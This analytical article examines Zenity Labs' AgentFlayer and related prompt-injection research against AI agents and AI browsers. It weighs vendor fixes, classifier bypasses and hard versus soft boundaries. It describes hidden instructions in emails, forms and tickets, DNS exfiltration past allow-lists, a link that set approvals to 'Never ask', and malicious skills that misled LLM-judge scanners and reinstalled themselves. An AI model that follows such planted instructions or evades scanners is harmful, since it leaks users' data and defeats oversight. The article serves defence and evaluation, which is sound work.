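The vendors' responses ranged from blocking the attack to leaving the risk with the customer:

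| Product | Response | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fixed for this attack | OpenAI strengthened its check on image addresses |
| Copilot Studio | Filtered | Microsoft blocked the emails, mainly with a classifier according to tests by Zenity Labs |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disputed | Salesforce told SecurityWeek it had fixed the flaw in July 2025; Zenity Labs reported in August that the attack still worked |
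| Cursor with Jira | Left to the customer | Cursor advised users to connect only trusted sources and exclude sensitive files |
| Gemini | Fixed, according to Google | Google told SecurityWeek it had added layered defences |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No fix listed | Microsoft closed the ticket, according to *Pwn the Enterprise* |

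## Does AgentFlayer show that connected AI agents cannot be secured?

Sharbat argues that language models don't reliably distinguish data from instructions, so anyone who can put text in front of a model can try to direct it. An agent can then use its tools to carry out the planted instructions. He makes this argument in two posts for Zenity Labs, the June 2025 introduction to the series and the July account of the Copilot Studio attack.

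A company can add a classifier to screen out malicious instructions, but Sharbat argues that it blocks only the wordings it recognises. An attacker can make the same request in another language or tone, or hide it behind a harmless topic. Sharbat compares the classifier to a deny list for malware, where adding one more sample doesn't solve the problem. The comparison is a little unfair because a classifier, unlike a deny list, can catch wordings it has never seen. It will still miss some, though, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

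He concludes from this that no agent is truly secure. He advises builders to think carefully about which tools they connect, restrict who can start the agent, and treat all outside data as a possible source of injections. He also advises them to expect that the agent may one day misuse everything they have given it.

The attacks show that particular products failed in particular set-ups. They can't prove that no connected agent can be secured, so that claim depends on the reasoning behind it. That reasoning makes it likely that an attacker can get any current model to follow planted instructions. But that doesn't mean an attacker can make any agent do serious harm, since an agent with no way to send data out can't leak it. Sharbat's own advice to limit an agent's tools assumes that such limits reduce the harm.

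### How much the victims had to do

One objection is that Zenity oversold the attacks by calling them zero-click. Its AgentFlayer campaign page defines the term as "no user interaction", and only one of the attacks meets that definition.

| Target | What the victim did | User present? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Nothing; the attacker's email started the agent | No |
| Salesforce Einstein | Asked for open cases, then asked about one of them | Yes |
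| Cursor with Jira | Asked the agent to work on a ticket | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Uploaded the attacker's file or, in press accounts, asked a question that led to a shared one | Yes |
| Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question, then acted on a false answer | Yes |

The objection is fair, but it barely weakens Sharbat's argument, because an agent that obeys a stranger during a routine request has still failed. The differences matter more for defence, because a company can tell its staff not to give ChatGPT files from strangers, but it can't tell its support team not to read support cases.

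The same confusion arose with SalesBleed, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that Zenity Labs published in September 2026. The attacker hides instructions in a submission to a public Web-to-Lead form, which turns a visitor's details into a sales record. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the theft required no interaction from the victim. But according to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, the instructions took effect only when an employee asked the AI to process the record. The attack therefore depended on the victim using the AI, though doing so was not a mistake.

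### Staged targets and real attackers

Zenity's targets were a copy of McKinsey's agent, a Salesforce test environment and dummy credentials. The Einstein attack needed an optional tool, and the token theft through Cursor needed an optional setting. These conditions limit what the demonstrations show about how many companies were exposed.

Tony Redmond of Office 365 IT Pros was sceptical of the Copilot Studio report until Microsoft's response persuaded him to take it seriously. He came to agree with Zenity that the fix stopped the attack as described and that attackers could find other wordings. He expects a "ping-pong contest of exploit followed by remediation", but thinks stopping employees from building agents would be an overreaction.

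Redmond was right to give weight to Microsoft's response. Zenity's copy ran on the same platform Microsoft's customers used, and Microsoft is unlikely to have rated the flaw critical if it existed only in Zenity's test. The copy is weaker evidence about McKinsey's own agent, which may have had protections Zenity couldn't see.

Whether criminals use these methods is a separate question. In 2025 Google played down the threat by saying that they rarely did. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. This shows that someone has attempted such attacks, but not that any agent sent a payment.

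Zenity also set up hundreds of decoy AI servers and agents to see who would attack them. The abstract of its talk, in Zenity's *Black Hat USA*, describes attackers who stole computing power and tried to run code and steal secrets. Much of that is ordinary hacking aimed at AI servers, so it is less informative about prompt injection than Zscaler's find.

### Zenity's commercial interest

Zenity sells security for AI agents and uses its research in its marketing. It advertises its protection for agents built with OpenAI's AgentKit as "Based on Zenity Labs research". In the week of Black Hat 2026, it announced a $125 million funding round, which brought its total funding to roughly $185 million. Its account of that week ends with an invitation to sign up for a product demonstration (Zenity, 2026).

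In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff argues that most people should stop doing offensive research, which means attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. The argument has some merit. Once everyone agrees that models are vulnerable, people learn little from another successful attack, even if it brings the attacker a good deal of publicity.

Zenity's commercial interest gives it a reason to pick striking cases and overstate them, as it did with the phrase "entire CRM databases". But that interest doesn't explain why OpenAI and Microsoft paid for the reports and changed their products. Brauchler (2025) shared Zenity's view of classifiers, saying in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the same conference, that "every guardrail can and will be bypassed".

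Other companies have kept finding the same weakness. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security used public forms to get data out of both Copilot Studio and Agentforce in April 2026. Microsoft had fixed the flaw described in Zenity's report a year earlier. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

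Many of these researchers also have something to sell. Blue41, which sells monitoring, reports in *Inside the AI Security Conclave* a consensus among academic and industry researchers that language models will always be vulnerable to determined attackers. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, so its view is stronger evidence. In a December 2025 post about its AI browser Atlas, it wrote that prompt injection, much like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

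Zenity's framing needs more care when a vendor denies any flaw. In October 2026, Sharbat and his colleague Lana Salameh published an overview of AgentCorruption, an attack on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. A single chat message made a public agent reveal its own temporary cloud credentials. With the default permissions, those credentials gave access to the source code, private conversations and stored keys of every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

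*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division called this "expected and documented behavior". The division still cut the default permissions sharply between June and September 2026. A company that had given its agent narrow permissions would have lost control of only that agent, no matter who was responsible for the original setting.

### Hard boundaries and their price

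On his blog, mbgsec, Bargury wrote that the main point of the 2025 talk was defence, and that people were wrong to believe AI would solve the problem. He sets out the alternative in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which distinguishes soft boundaries from hard ones. A soft boundary relies on a model's judgement. The developer trains the model to ignore a stranger's instructions, tells it to do so, or uses a second model to clean the text first. A hard boundary is a limit in ordinary code.

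Bargury accepts that attackers can get past both hard and soft boundaries. They get past a hard boundary through a software bug, which engineers can find and fix. When a soft boundary fails, he writes, "it's the system working as intended", because a model is only ever likely to behave correctly. He says only strict control over where data can go had kept his own team from achieving zero-click attacks. His position is more hopeful than Sharbat's slogan, because developers can put a hard boundary around a model even though nobody can put one inside it.

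Hard boundaries have a mixed record in practice. Within weeks of Bargury's post, Zenity had presented ways to bypass two of his examples: Einstein's handling of search results and ChatGPT's check on image addresses. Einstein's code worked as its engineers intended, but the rule it enforced was too narrow.

SalesBleed exposed a similar gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak, Noma Security's 2025 attack, by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. Zenity still got company names and deal sizes out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address for a site's name. The lookup goes to a server that the name's owner controls, so an attacker who owns the name can read data written into it. Zenity reported the bypass in June 2026, and according to Poireault, Salesforce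 had fully fixed it by 18 August.

A more ambitious approach is to build the whole agent around the boundary. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second extracts what the program needs from the outside material, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

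When the travel agency's clerk asks for a summary of new enquiries, the planning model writes a program that reads the inbox, has the other model summarise each message and shows the result. The outsider's hidden passage can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that searches for passports. If the clerk asks the agent to email a customer's documents to somebody, the software also checks whether the recipient is allowed to have them.

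CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the software asks the user for permission too often, the user may stop reading the requests. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and where its data goes, but the agent can still repeat false claims when it summarises a dishonest email.

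How well such a design works depends on the agent's job. It would probably have protected the copy of McKinsey's agent, whose task was to pass each enquiry to a consultant, not to send records to the person enquiring. Cursor is harder to protect because developers want it to follow the instructions in a ticket, and a planner can't plan that work without reading them. For Cursor, the useful limits are on which files it can open and which sites it can contact.

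Bargury worries that companies won't accept hard boundaries because they limit what agents can do. He compares such a boundary to surgery that removes a whole organ just to be safe. He lists several boundaries that AI companies had already dropped under market pressure, including Anthropic's early reluctance to let Claude browse the web.

### AI browsers

AI browsers show how much usefulness is at stake. For three decades, ordinary browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, a rule in code that keeps one website from reading what the user has open on another. An agent that reads one site and then acts on another while logged in as the user has to bypass that separation to do its task.

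At Black Hat in August 2026, Bargury and Stav Cohen of Zenity Labs presented PleaseFix, a group of attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* describes a malicious email that made Claude in Chrome extract Gmail data and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker. On Comet, a calendar invitation let attackers steal local files and take over a password manager account. Some of the companies issued fixes, while others said the browsers were working as intended.

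Parts of the problem can be patched, although Bargury told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away." Zenity itself recommends code that stops a browser agent from opening files on the user's computer, which would block that part of the Comet attack whatever the model did. Google Drive is harder to protect this way, because a user might well ask the agent to share a file.

AgentForger, the one-click flaw that Zenity found in ChatGPT's tool for building agents, is poor evidence that agents can't be secured, because the fault was in a web page. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the page accepted instructions written into its web address and ran them at once, as if the user had typed them. OpenAI removed that feature four days after Zenity's report, and the attack stopped working.

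AgentFlayer does show that a safeguard can look like a hard limit without being one. An approval step doesn't protect anyone if the text it is meant to control can switch it off, and the attacker's instructions were for the page to set every approval for the new agent to "Never ask".

### How often injections still work

The best argument for soft boundaries, as Bargury puts it, is that AI companies are building systems capable enough to enforce them strictly. Newer models have made this more plausible. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and measures how often the model carries them out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 33.3% of test cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 7.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 failed in 10.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 did worst, at 91.4%.

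PromptArmor designed its attacks to beat strong models, so these success rates don't represent the risk from an average malicious email. The rates also have wide margins of error, about two percentage points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon. Still, the drop between model generations is too large to be due to chance.

A low attack success rate protects a single user against one attempt much better than it protects a company against an attacker who keeps trying. If each email had an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent thirty would get through at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent. One attack may fail against a model every time while another always works, and a burst of strange emails may alert somebody. But email costs almost nothing to send, and a customer service agent's inbox has to accept it from anyone.

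### From reading instructions to watching behaviour

Sharbat and Bargury returned to Black Hat on 6 August 2026 with a talk on malicious skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. Public registries offer skills for download, and scanners check their code and text, in some cases using a language model as the judge. The talk's abstract describes skills that evaded the scanners with simple instructions saying there was nothing to see.

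The researchers proposed an "agent detonation chamber", named after the sealed environments in which analysts run suspected malware. A live agent uses the skill in an isolated system containing fake credentials and sensitive-looking files. Software records which sites the agent contacts, which files it touches and what it installs. The verdict depends on how well this activity matches the skill's stated purpose.

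The researchers say in their abstract that they ran tens of thousands of skills and found hundreds of malicious ones, but Zenity (2026) wrote "dozens" in its press release. More than 30% of the dangerous skills made the agent download files from an attacker and run them. One included instructions for the agent to reinstall it if anybody deleted it. Another had more than 250,000 installs and had gone unnoticed for several months. An install doesn't necessarily mean that anything was stolen, but strangers had put these skills in public registries, which answers part of the complaint about staged targets.

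The talk extends Sharbat's 2025 argument about classifiers. An attacker who can manipulate one model into misbehaving can also manipulate another into approving the attacker's text, so he and Bargury stopped relying on a model to judge the text and recorded events in the operating system instead. In 2025 Sharbat told builders to watch who could send text to an agent and which tools it had. The advice now also covers the skills that an agent's own users install.

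However, a skill can pass detonation and turn malicious later. Zenity describes a similar campaign in which attackers copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a clean record, and only then added instructions to steal credentials. A detonation chamber would have to test each new version. It would also miss a skill that fetches its instructions from the web if those instructions were harmless during the test. If an agent has no access to credentials, such a skill can't steal them through it, even if no one has detected the skill.
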